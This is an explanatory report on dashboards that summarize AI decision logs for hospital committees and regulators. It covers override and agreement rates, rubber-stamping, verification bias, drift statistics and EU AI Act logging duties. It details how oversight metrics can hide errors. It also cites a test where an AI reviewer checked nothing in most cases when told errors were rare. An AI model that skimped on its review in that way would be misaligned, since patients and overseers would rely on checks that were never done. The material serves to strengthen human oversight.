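# Dashboards for presenting autonomous system decision logs to non-technical overseers

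## What decision logs record and who has to read them

An autonomous system that renews prescriptions, scores patients by risk or drives a car usually records each decision it makes in a decision log. A log soon grows to thousands or millions of entries, more than anyone can read, so the people responsible for the system mostly work from a dashboard, a regularly updated display of counts, rates and charts drawn from the log. Some hospitals have built such dashboards for their own committees. Many of the readers are physicians, patient representatives or civil servants with no statistical training. How well they can supervise the system depends on what the log contains, how the dashboard summarizes it, and what each reader has to decide.

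### One entry in a log

Take an invented example. An AI system handles requests to renew prescriptions, as one does in a pilot in the US state of Utah. One morning it stores this entry, to which a physician and a clinic later add:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time and version | 3 March 2026, 09:42; software version 3.2 |
| Request | Renew lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, 10 mg daily for 90 days |
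| Inputs | Age 71; blood pressure 132/84, as reported by the patient; no reported side effects; last kidney and potassium test 14 months ago |
| Score | 0.93 |
| Threshold | 0.90 |
| Action | Approve |
| Reviewer's response | Physician endorsed the approval at 16:05, after 11 seconds |
| Later outcome | 31 March: blood test shows dangerously high potassium; clinic stops the drug |

The score is the system's estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, of whether renewal is appropriate. The threshold is the score above which the system acts on its own. If the score had been 0.85, the system would have escalated the case, meaning it would have left the decision to a human. Refusals in this example follow a fixed rule that turns down any request for an opioid, whatever the score. If the score is meant as a probability, about 93% of the requests that score 0.93 should turn out to be appropriate. This match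 between predicted and observed frequencies is called calibration, and a reader cannot check it from a single entry.

Unlike the other fields, the outcome field arrived four weeks late and from a different database, and somebody had to link it to the right entry. The field may well stay empty, which can mean that the patient did well, that the patient went to another clinic, or that nobody checked.

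Even when the field is filled in, it does not show whether the approval was a mistake, because potassium can rise for reasons no one could have foreseen in March. Judging the approval requires a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the right decision, made independently of the system. Two physicians could supply one by judging the request from the patient's chart without seeing the score. The endorsement at 16:05 does not qualify because that physician saw the system's answer first.

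### From entries to summaries

Suppose 1,000 requests came in during March, and the system approved 820, escalated 130 and refused 50. The lisinopril entry is one of the 820 approvals, but that count doesn't show the drug, the patient's age or the old blood test.

Physicians then reviewed 200 of the 820 approvals, picked at random, and reversed 6. The override rate is the share of decisions that a person reversed, here 6/200 or 3%. The agreement rate, also called concordance, is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer endorsed, here 97%. Both rates need a stated denominator, because dividing the same 6 reversals by all 820 approvals lowers the override rate to 0.7%. The case of the patient with high potassium is one of the 194 endorsements, so it raises the agreement rate.

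An override rate also combines unlike cases. Suppose 10 of the 200 reviewed patients had a blood test more than a year old, and physicians reversed 5 of those approvals but only 1 of the other 190. The override rate is 50% in the first group and about 0.5% in the second, but the dashboard shows 3%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, lists "aggregation masking clinically meaningful errors" among the ways dashboards and audit logs fail, along with incomplete logging and a lack of clinical detail. The warning comes from an illustrative example about AI that reads head scans, written by co-authors with expertise in the field, who did not measure how often the masking happens. The arithmetic above shows only that a small group with a high error rate can be enough to cause it.

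A score distribution keeps more of the log than a rate does. It sorts all 1,000 scores into bins, usually drawn as a histogram, and the lisinopril entry falls in the bar from 0.9 to 1.0. The reader can see how many cases score close to the threshold, where a small change in the software would flip many decisions. The distribution doesn't link scores to later events, so a 0.93 that ended in a clinic counts the same as one that ended well.

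A trend plots the rate for each month in order, reducing about 12,000 entries to a dozen points. It can show drift, which is a change over time in the cases, the scores, or the relation between scores and outcomes. But each point averages over its month, so if version 3.3 replaced version 3.2 on 20 March, the March point mixes the two versions. Rates also move by chance, so some dashboards use a control chart, a time chart with computed limits that separate ordinary variation from a change worth investigating.

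These losses do less harm when readers can trace a chart back to the log entries behind it. Gaube and colleagues describe equipment for hospital safety teams that includes dashboards, audit logs and tools for replaying single cases.

### Reviewers, overseers and their decisions

The physician who spent 11 seconds on the lisinopril renewal is a reviewer, someone who checks single decisions. An overseer, such as a hospital committee or a regulator, judges the whole system from summaries and can demand that it be changed or stopped. A physician who signs renewals and also sits on the committee holds both roles.

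The distinction follows, with one change of vocabulary, the architecture that Gaube and colleagues propose. They separate a task layer (the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them) from an oversight layer that watches it, with its own staff, tools and rules. They then divide the oversight layer by what people do there:

- Real-time oversight halts or corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's report.
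- Systemic oversight looks at many cases over days or weeks and leads to retraining, redesign or new procedures.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

Gaube and colleagues call people at every level overseers. When discussing dashboards, it helps to reserve "reviewer" for people who handle single cases, because reviewers look at a patient's chart while overseers look at a percentage.

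At each level, overseers repeatedly monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. In the invented example, the age of the blood test is in the log but not on the dashboard, so a committee lacks that information however carefully it reads. To intervene, an overseer needs the authority and skill to act, and a suitable action has to exist. A committee that can exclude patients without a recent blood test is much better placed than one that can only switch the system off for everybody.

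The framework combines earlier research and expert discussion. Its template has been tried on four written cases (hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and head scans), but no trial has yet shown that oversight arranged this way catches more errors. The exercise did reveal one flaw in the hiring case, where two people had formal oversight duties and each might have left the job to the other.

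The information an overseer needs from a dashboard depends on the decision they have to make. Clinicians, for example, have to decide whether to rely on the system and how closely to check it, so they need error rates for patients like their own, with wrong approvals reported separately from needless escalations. An overall override rate of 3% is little use to a kidney clinic if the errors cluster in patients with kidney disease.

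Patient advocates ask whether the system treats the people they speak for as well as it treats others. They need the same figures broken down by age, language or disability, including those for refusals and escalations, since a patient whose request goes to a human may wait longer for the drug. Small groups are hard to assess from a sample. If 20 of the 1,000 requests in March came from patients who needed an interpreter, the physicians' random sample would contain about four of them, too few to show whether they were treated fairly. Advocates also tend to have no formal role in oversight. In the head-scan example of Gaube and colleagues, the oversight staff are radiologists, safety teams, system designers, compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators, and patients appear mainly as a source of claims. The insulin-pump example is an exception, because the patients themselves supervise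 the device from hour to hour.

Regulators decide whether to permit, restrict or stop a system. In the head-scan example, a hospital's senior staff can narrow or suspend use of the software, while regulators can order retraining, restrict deployment, impose sanctions or withdraw certification. Regulators measure the system against formal requirements rather than one hospital's preferences, so they need every company to compute its figures the same way in every period.

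### Approval before action, review afterwards and sampled review

The same override rate can mean quite different things depending on when the reviewers look and at how many cases.

With approval before action, no renewal reaches the pharmacy until a physician has signed it. Each of the system's approvals therefore gets a physician's response, and correctly reversing one prevents harm. However, the outcomes depend on both the system and the physicians. If the physicians catch every bad renewal, the outcome data will look good no matter how many bad ones the system proposed.

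With review afterwards, the system acts at once and a physician checks the decision later (about six hours later in the invented entry). A reversal then corrects an action already taken, and its value depends on the delay, because the patient may already have collected the drug and taken the first dose. A dashboard for such a system should therefore show how long reviews take as well as their outcomes.

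Under sampled review, physicians check only some decisions, so 620 of the approvals in the March figures have no reviewer's response. Software that counts those blanks as agreement would report an agreement rate of 814/820, or 99.3%, while the rate among reviewed cases is 97%. How staff choose the sample matters just as much. Because the 200 reviewed cases were drawn at random, one can estimate that physicians would have reversed about 19 of the 620 approvals they never saw. If staff had picked the 200 lowest scores instead, that estimate would have no basis.

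An organisation may well change arrangements as its confidence grows, and the override rate can jump or drop on the day of the switch even though the software is the same. Under any arrangement, escalated cases need to be counted separately. A human decides them from the start, so there is no system decision to override, and including them in the denominator makes the rate look lower than it is.

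All of these arrangements depend on the reviewer's attention, which automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken. In their legal analysis *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) write that clinicians frequently rely on AI scores and recommendations even where they formally keep the authority to decide, citing a 2012 systematic review and a 2026 randomised trial among physicians with training in AI. Working conditions can worsen this bias, and Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. An endorsement after 11 seconds and one after five minutes of reading the chart count equally in an agreement rate, and overseers can distinguish them only if the log stores the duration of each review.

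### Legal duties in the European Union

Companies have their own reasons to keep logs, such as finding faults in their software, but in the European Union the law will also require them to. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or helps keep a product safe, and that product both falls under a law listed in the Act's Annex I, such as the law on medical devices, and needs an outside assessment. A system is also high-risk if Annex III lists its use, such as ranking emergency calls. Prescription software would probably be high-risk as a medical device. Khan and Saeed point to a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice under which software that checks a patient's data for contraindications, interactions or excessive doses may count as a medical device.

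Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The records have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the supplier and the organisation that uses the system. The article prescribes particular fields only for one type of biometric system. It doesn't mention scores, thresholds or overrides for prescription software. Khan and Saeed take it to mean that medical systems should log model versions, inputs, outputs, timestamps, user interactions, overrides and adverse events. Their list is sensible, but it goes well beyond the article's wording.

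Article 14 covers human oversight. According to Khan and Saeed, in medicine it calls for mechanisms that let clinicians understand, question, override or suspend decisions made with AI support.

Article 26 sets out the duties of "deployers", the organisations that use a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer such as a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for medicine, because a hospital that kept logs only for that long could not link a kidney injury discovered in the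 eighth month to the decision that preceded it. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, but this duty covers only the uses in Annex III. Prescription software that counts as high-risk solely because it is a medical device would fall outside it.

Article 72 requires suppliers to monitor their systems after sale under a written plan. For medical AI, Khan and Saeed suggest that this monitoring should cover input drift, the distribution of outputs, calibration, subgroup results and patterns in physicians' overrides, all shown in a dashboard. They present this as a proposal not yet tested in practice.

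As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, including medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people equally well. Where it does, the Commission may limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15, including logging and human oversight.

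The monitoring duty in Article 72 also appears to start on the later dates, because it binds only suppliers of high-risk systems and the rules that define that class start then. Article 72 itself is outside the postponed part of the Act, and its general starting date of 2 August 2026 has passed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with an optional template for suppliers. In the meantime, makers of medical software in Europe must still carry out the post-sale surveillance required under the older Medical Device Regulation.

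## Statistical reasoning: what an override rate can and cannot show

Khan and Saeed want the monitoring dashboard to show physicians' overrides. The override rate is easy to compute because the log already holds the reviewers' responses. A committee may read a 10% override rate as a measure of the system's errors, or of how carefully the physicians check. The rate depends on both, as some simple algebra shows.

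### Three unknowns in one number

Every override reverses either a wrong decision or a right one. So, writing P for probability:

override rate = P(system wrong) × P(override, given wrong) + P(system right) × P(override, given right)

P(override, given wrong) is the reviewers' catch rate, and P(override, given right) is their false-reversal rate. Since P(system right) is 1 minus P(system wrong), the right-hand side has three unknowns: the system's error rate, the catch rate and the false-reversal rate. The log gives only the override rate on the left-hand side, and many combinations of the three unknowns produce the same value.

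Take two invented clinics. In each, the system makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and physicians review them all.

| | Clinic A, system wrong | Clinic A, system right | Clinic B, system wrong | Clinic B, system right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician overrode | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Physician endorsed | 20 | 880 | 90 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 100 | 900 |

Both clinics report an override rate of 10%, but physicians missed 20 errors in Clinic A and 90 in Clinic B. Clinic B's physicians reversed 10% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, as one would expect if they had chosen at random. Counting both the missed errors and the right decisions that were reversed, Clinic A ended up with 40 wrong decisions and Clinic B with 180. With no review, Clinic B would have had 100.

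The log gives the row totals (100 overrides and 900 endorsements). Filling in the cells requires a reference standard for both endorsed and overridden cases. A second review of the overrides alone would find that 80 of Clinic A's 100 were justified, and the result would be the same if the physicians had endorsed 300 errors instead of 20.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The over-reliance rate is 20% in Clinic A and 90% in Clinic B, and the under-reliance rate is about 2% in Clinic A and 10% in Clinic B. Eight of the 22 studies in the review report how often people agreed with the AI, but agreement alone doesn't show whether the advice was correct. Ten studies use a finer scheme that also accounts for what the person had decided before seeing the advice.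 A physician who would have approved the renewal anyway has not relied on the system by agreeing with it. That scheme could not be used with most prescription logs, because the physician sees the system's decision before deciding.

A rise in the override rate is just as ambiguous. Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to language models acting as overseers, separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they tell flawed work from sound work) from their criterion (how much evidence of a problem they need before rejecting it). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that accuracy and agreement figures can hide a shift in the criterion. Suppose a manager urges Clinic A's physicians to be stricter, and they start acting on weaker evidence while their sensitivity stays the same. Under the theory's standard model, if their catch rate rises from 80%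 to 90%, their false reversals rise from about 2% to 6%, and the override rate goes from 10% to 14%. Ten errors pass instead of 20, and about 52 patients lose a valid renewal instead of 20. The override rate has risen even though neither the software nor the physicians' ability to tell good renewals from bad has changed.

When the system's error rate is known from another source, the override rate limits how many of the errors reviewers could have caught. If an independent audit finds errors in 10% of decisions and physicians override only 3%, they caught at most 30% of the errors. At least 7% of all decisions are errors that passed, even if every override was justified. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of oversight in software security, Ghanem (2026) applies the same comparison to the extreme case and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above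 zero is not reviewing it. The comparison can expose weak review, but even an exact match between the two rates, as at Clinic B, doesn't show that review is good.

### Why the rate falls

Suppose Clinic A's override rate drops from 10% to about 6% within a year. At least three different histories would produce that drop.

| What changed | System errors per 1,000 | Errors caught | Right decisions reversed | Override rate | Errors that passed |
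|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10.0% | 20 |
| Better software | 50 | 40 | 21 | 6.1% | 10 |
| Easier cases | 50 | 40 | 21 | 6.1% | 10 |
| Tired reviewers | 100 | 45 | 16 | 6.1% | 55 |

In the "easier cases" row, the software has not changed. It still errs in 42% of complicated renewals and 2% of simple ones, but complicated renewals have fallen from 20% of the workload to 7.5%. A patient with a complicated case faces the same risk of an error as last year, and the overall error rate will rise again if those patients return.

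Software development provides data on this problem. AI coding agents propose changes to shared programs, and a human reviewer approves the change, asks for corrections or just comments. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for corrections, the nearest equivalent of an override, fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

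Yu and colleagues then tried to find out why. The proposed changes had not become smaller, which counts against the explanation that cases got easier. A reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against better software, since that should have affected all reviewers at about the same time. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Comments per review dropped by 22%. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which people check less after a run of good experiences. They may be right, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the study did not measure code quality directly. A committee that sees only a falling override rate has much less evidence than Yu and colleagues had.

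A dashboard that advertises few errors may also lead physicians to check less, which would lower the override rate further. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that reviewed financial drafts, some of which contained one planted wrong figure, after it was told how common errors were. The model checked more when the stated rate was higher, and at 2% it checked nothing in three cases out of four. The test involved one model and no people, so physicians may not behave the same way.

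### When rubber-stamping looks like success

Reviewers who approve everything without reading it produce an override rate of zero, an agreement rate of 100% and very short waiting times, all of which most dashboards would show as good results.

*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) presents a method for working out from usage logs how deeply a company's staff have adopted an AI tool. To reach the stage that Young calls Transform, a user needs at least six active weeks, long sessions at least 60% of the time and a task success rate of at least 55%. None of these conditions depends on whether anyone examined the output. Young warns that a group which accepts the AI's work without reading it, with high completion, few escalations and no overrides, is the one "the present instrument would score most favorably". This warning follows from how the score is built, even though Young tested the method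 only on simulated users.

Young's remedy is to record whether each piece of work was completed without review, reviewed and accepted, overridden, escalated, or abandoned. Unreviewed completions suggest that staff are bypassing the check if the rules require a physician's signature, but they are the intended result if the system is supposed to act alone. Young specified these categories but did not implement them, partly because software can recognise an override only by linking a later human action to an earlier output, and many production systems do not store that link.

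Even these five categories do not separate careful endorsements from hasty ones, though written comments help a little. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at one company, the share of code changes that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around 50%. An approval rate alone would not have shown this drop.

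It would be a mistake for a committee worried about rubber-stamping to demand a minimum override rate, because reviewers can meet any quota the way Clinic B's physicians did. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the rate.

### What counts as an override, and out of how many

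Suppose the system approves 1,000 renewals and physicians open 400 of them. They cancel 8, change the dose or quantity in 12, and hold another 20 until the patient has had a blood test. The same log supports at least four override rates:

| Definition | Calculation | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled, out of all approvals | 8/1,000 | 0.8% |
| Cancelled, out of those reviewed | 8/400 | 2% |
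| Cancelled or changed, out of those reviewed | 20/400 | 5% |
| Cancelled, changed or held, out of those reviewed | 40/400 | 10% |

All four figures are correct, and the largest is more than twelve times the smallest. A company that wants to look safe can report the figure in the top row without lying.

The code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied show the same effect in real data. Requests for corrections made up 11.2% of the earlier reviews, but about 27% of those that reached a verdict, because most reviews ended in a comment with no verdict. Comparisons between organisations are even less reliable. Young found that sellers of customer-service agents report that their systems resolve between about 40% and 85% of cases unaided, but the sellers define "resolve" inconsistently. Most published override rates from hospitals count dismissed pop-up alerts rather than reversals of decisions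 the system has already made.

Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, suggest that a definition should specify which patients were eligible, whether the output appeared in front of a clinician, which actions count as a response, and over what follow-up period outcomes are counted. Specifying whether the output appeared keeps unopened cases from counting as agreement, the error behind the 99.3% agreement rate in the March figures. Nobody has tested the framework in use, and two of its authors work for a company that makes diagnostic software, but these requirements are ordinary good measurement. One line under the chart would be enough to state the definition: "cancellations within 72 hours, as a share of approvals that a physician opened".

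### When the reviewed cases are not typical

Many organisations send their reviewers mostly the doubtful cases, which is a sensible use of physicians' time but means that the raw rate needs correcting. In this invented month, staff reviewed half of the approvals that scored just above the threshold and only one in twenty of the others:

| Score | Approvals | Reviewed | Errors found | Each found error stands for | Estimated errors |
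|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above threshold | 200 | 100 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Higher | 800 | 40 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 21 | | 60 |

The raw error rate is 21/140, or 15%. The correction multiplies each error by the inverse of the share of decisions reviewed in its group, so an error from a group where one decision in 20 was reviewed counts as 20 errors. The corrected rate is 60/1,000, or 6%. The correction also lowers the share of errors just above the threshold from 95% to about two thirds.

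Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50. They take biopsies from 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Going by the biopsies alone, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. After weighting the results to account for the share of each group that had biopsies, the estimate falls to 57%.

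Cronin and Vickers don't think weighting solves the problem. If the biopsies had found two cancers among the normal scans, the corrected figure would have been 77%, and with one it would have been 87%, so a single patient out of 500 changes the result by ten points. The prescription table has the same weakness, because its one high-scoring error accounts for 20 of the 60 estimated errors. The corrected rate would be 4% if the reviewers had found no high-scoring errors and 8% if they had found two. Adding more cases doesn't help much unless they include more of the rare errors. In Cronin and Vickers' simulations, studies of 5,000 people with 10% verified were about as imprecise as a fully verified study of 100.

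Weighting also assumes that, within each group, the reviewed cases resemble the unreviewed ones. The newer methods that Arifin and Yusof (2025) propose in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* still depend on this assumption. It fails if physicians open a case because of something in the chart that the log doesn't record. And if nobody reviews any high-scoring approvals, that group has no reviewed cases to weight.

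Adding random checks from the start is the practical answer. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) have an expert check every decision whose confidence score is below a moving threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. Each error found in a random check counts for more, as in the table, and raises the threshold, so the expert sees more cases. The method keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target, whatever the quality of the scores. However, the guarantee is weaker when errors are rare. With random checks of 5% and a typical step size of 0.1, which sets how fast the threshold moves, the share is guaranteed to be within 3 percentage points of the target after 1,000 expected errors, but only within 30 points after 100. The method also assumes that the expert is always right.

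### Pooled groups and reversed trends

A change in the mix of patients can do more than exaggerate a trend. In the next example, it reverses one:

| | March: overrides | March: rate | June: overrides | June: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple renewals | 10 of 500 | 2% | 27 of 900 | 3% |
| Complicated renewals | 90 of 500 | 18% | 25 of 100 | 25% |
| All renewals | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 52 of 1,000 | 5.2% |

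The override rate rose for both simple and complicated renewals, yet the overall rate fell by almost half because far fewer complicated renewals came in. This pattern is called Simpson's paradox. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, attribute it to an overlooked factor that is unevenly spread between the groups being compared. The best-known real case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, although women had the higher admission rate in most departments (*Causal Confirmation Measures*).

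A dashboard can remove the effect of the changed patient mix by applying June's override rates to March's patients. Half at 3% and half at 25% gives 14%, up from 10% in March. A manager planning physicians' hours needs June's actual rate of 5.2%, while a committee asking whether the system or its review has changed for a given kind of patient needs the separate rates. If the software caused the change in the mix, for instance because a new version escalates most complicated renewals, adjusting for the mix would hide one of the system's effects.

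Override rates can also be split by specialty, ward and seniority, as Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend. A senior specialist who rejects most recommendations and a junior doctor who accepts most of them could average out to an unremarkable rate, even though the specialist may be dealing with a badly tuned system and the junior doctor may need training. However, every split leaves fewer cases in each group, which makes each group's rate less precise.

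### Small counts, and counts of zero

In the March figures for the invented prescription system, physicians reversed 6 of 200 randomly chosen approvals, or 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. Smaller samples give much wider intervals, such as the 4% to 27% that Cronin and Vickers give for 5 cases out of 40.

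Suppose that in April the physicians reverse 12 of 200. The observed rate has doubled, and a chart would show a steep climb. But if the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, up or down, about 15% of the time. A committee should look at the 12 cases before it calls the supplier.

A count of zero harms is especially easy to misread as proof of safety. If the true rate of harm is p, the probability of seeing no harms in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit of roughly 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30. With no harms in 250 cases, the upper limit is 3/250, or 1.2%, so a system that handles 100,000 renewals a year could still harm up to 1,200 patients a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would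 require about 3,000 cases without a harm.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, in connection with drug safety, that the rule also works for subgroups. If 50 of the 250 patients had kidney disease, the limit for them is about 6%. The same source cautions that the rule can make an unseen harm look more frequent than it is. The 1.2% limit for all 250 patients is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower.

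All of this assumes that somebody would have noticed a harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harms, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the clinic hears about only half of the harms, the limit for 250 cases doubles to 2.4%. If it checks the log after a week but kidney damage takes a month to appear, finding no harms is very weak evidence of safety.

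### Figures to read beside the override rate

Review time is the easiest measure to add. A median of 11 seconds for cases that take a competent physician two minutes is a strong sign of rubber-stamping. Ghanem suggests comparing the time reviewers take with the time available to them, and watching the length of the queue. The log has to record time spent actively reading, though. In the data that Yu and colleagues analysed, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because work sat in the queue for longer, while comments declined. A dashboard that treated this interval as reading time would have made reviewers look more than three times as careful. Even active reading time is only a hint, because some cases need only ten seconds and a reviewer can leave a case open without reading it.

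Planted test cases measure the catch rate directly. Staff slip in renewals with a known fault, such as a dangerous drug combination, and count how many the physicians stop. They must also make sure that none of these renewals reaches a pharmacy. The sample is usually small. Even if physicians stop all 30 of 30 planted cases, the rule of three shows that their miss rate could still be about 10%. Physicians may also learn to recognise the planted cases, so Ghanem advises replacing them regularly and keeping them secret. The planted cases may also be easier to spot than the system's own mistakes. To check this, Ghanem divides the miss rate on real errors by the miss rate on planted ones. If physicians miss 10% of the planted errors and 30% of the real ones, the ratio is 3, and the test overstates their catch rate on real errors. Measuring the miss rate on real errors again requires a reference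 standard.

The physician could also record a decision before the system's answer appears. Ghanem recommends this, as does *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which also proposes written reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing. Recording the decision first would provide the missing information about whether the physician changed it after seeing the system's answer. It would also use up much of the time the system was meant to save, so a clinic might do it for one case in twenty.

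Blinded re-review comes closest to filling in the two-by-two table. A second physician judges a random sample of both endorsed and overridden cases without seeing the system's answer or the colleague's. A random 200 of Clinic A's 1,000 decisions would contain about 20 system errors, 16 of them caught, which would put the catch rate between 56% and 94%. In Clinic B, about 2 of 20 errors would be caught, which would put the rate between 1% and 32%. These ranges don't overlap, so 200 re-reviews would probably be enough to tell apart two clinics with identical override rates. If the system erred in only 1% of cases, the sample would contain about two errors, too few for a useful estimate of the catch rate.

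The second physician also makes mistakes, and these distort the measured catch rate. Suppose the re-reviewers wrongly call 5% of Clinic A's correct decisions errors. That adds 45 false errors across the full 1,000 decisions. The first physicians had rightly endorsed nearly all of those 45 decisions, so the measured catch rate drops from 80% to 56%. Having two people judge each case independently and publishing how often they disagree gives the committee some idea of how far to trust the table.

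## Statistical reasoning: score distributions, drift and accuracy over time

Re-reviewing 200 decisions takes physicians hours, whereas the system logs a score for every case without extra work. Companies therefore often watch the scores for early signs of trouble. But scores can change because the patients, the software or the measurements have changed, which does not necessarily make the decisions worse.

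### Reading a histogram and its threshold

Leaving out the 50 opioid refusals, the invented prescription system's scores for March might have looked like this:

| Score | Requests | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 15 | Escalated |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 25 | Escalated |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 90 | Escalated |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 310 | Approved |
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 510 | Approved |

On a histogram of these scores, a vertical line at 0.90 marks the threshold. The bars to the right of the line show the requests the system handled alone, which were 820 of 950 (86%). Most of the escalated requests (90 of 130) fall just below the line.

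Suppose a new software version raises every score by 0.02. If the scores are spread evenly within each bar of the histogram, about 36 requests that a human would have decided now go straight to the pharmacy. If the new version instead lowers every score by 0.02, about 124 more requests fall below the threshold, and escalations nearly double, from 130 to 254. Yet the average score, about 0.94, moves by no more than 0.02 in either case. The histogram shows this risk only if the threshold falls on the edge of a bar, because a bar from 0.85 to 0.95, for example, would mix approvals with escalations.

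Averages also hide clusters. Suppose nurses respond to patients whose risk score exceeds 0.6. On Ward A, 50 patients score about 0.1 and 50 score about 0.7, while on Ward B all 100 score about 0.4. Both wards average 0.4, but nurses respond to 50 patients on Ward A and to none on Ward B. Averages can also hide changes over time. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out that in credit scoring, one change among applicants can push scores up while another pushes them down. If these changes cancel out, an analyst who checks only the average will wrongly conclude that nothing has changed.

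### The population stability index

Banks commonly compare two distributions with a single number, the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a hospital's model sorted patients into three risk groups when the hospital installed it, and the shares have since changed:

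| Risk group | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% | −0.10 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | +0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| High | 10% | 15% | +0.05 | 0.405 | 0.020 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.047 |

A group adds to the total whether it grows or shrinks, so the changes can't cancel out. The total here is about 0.05, and anything below 0.1 is customarily considered stable. But the high-risk group has grown by half, so if a nurse visits every high-risk patient, 1,000 patients now need 150 visits instead of 100.

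Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the custom to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 required no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 called for investigation, and a value above 0.25 could mean rebuilding the model. Lewis did not link these cut-offs to any particular size of shift or to the number of cases.

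How to interpret a PSI depends heavily on the number of cases. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (bins − 1) / cases. For three bins and 1,000 patients that is 0.002, so a PSI of 0.047 is far more than chance would explain. With 100 patients, chance would produce a PSI of 0.047 or more about one time in ten.

False alarms are more likely with more bins. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases with no real change, the PSI reached 0.25 in 2% of samples with five bins and 24% with ten. With 500 cases, it almost never reached 0.25, even after a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1. Potgieter and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect change, though a shift that small only just qualifies for investigation under Lewis's scheme.

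Daily monitoring makes the problem worse. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew 30 daily batches from an unchanging dataset and calculated the PSI using ten bins and an alarm cut-off of 0.2. With 50 cases a day, the PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases, it raised one on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more, it raised none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size. Singh also writes that a stricter cut-off to allow for repeated testing greatly reduces false alarms, but the false-alarm counts in the detailed results are identical with and without it.

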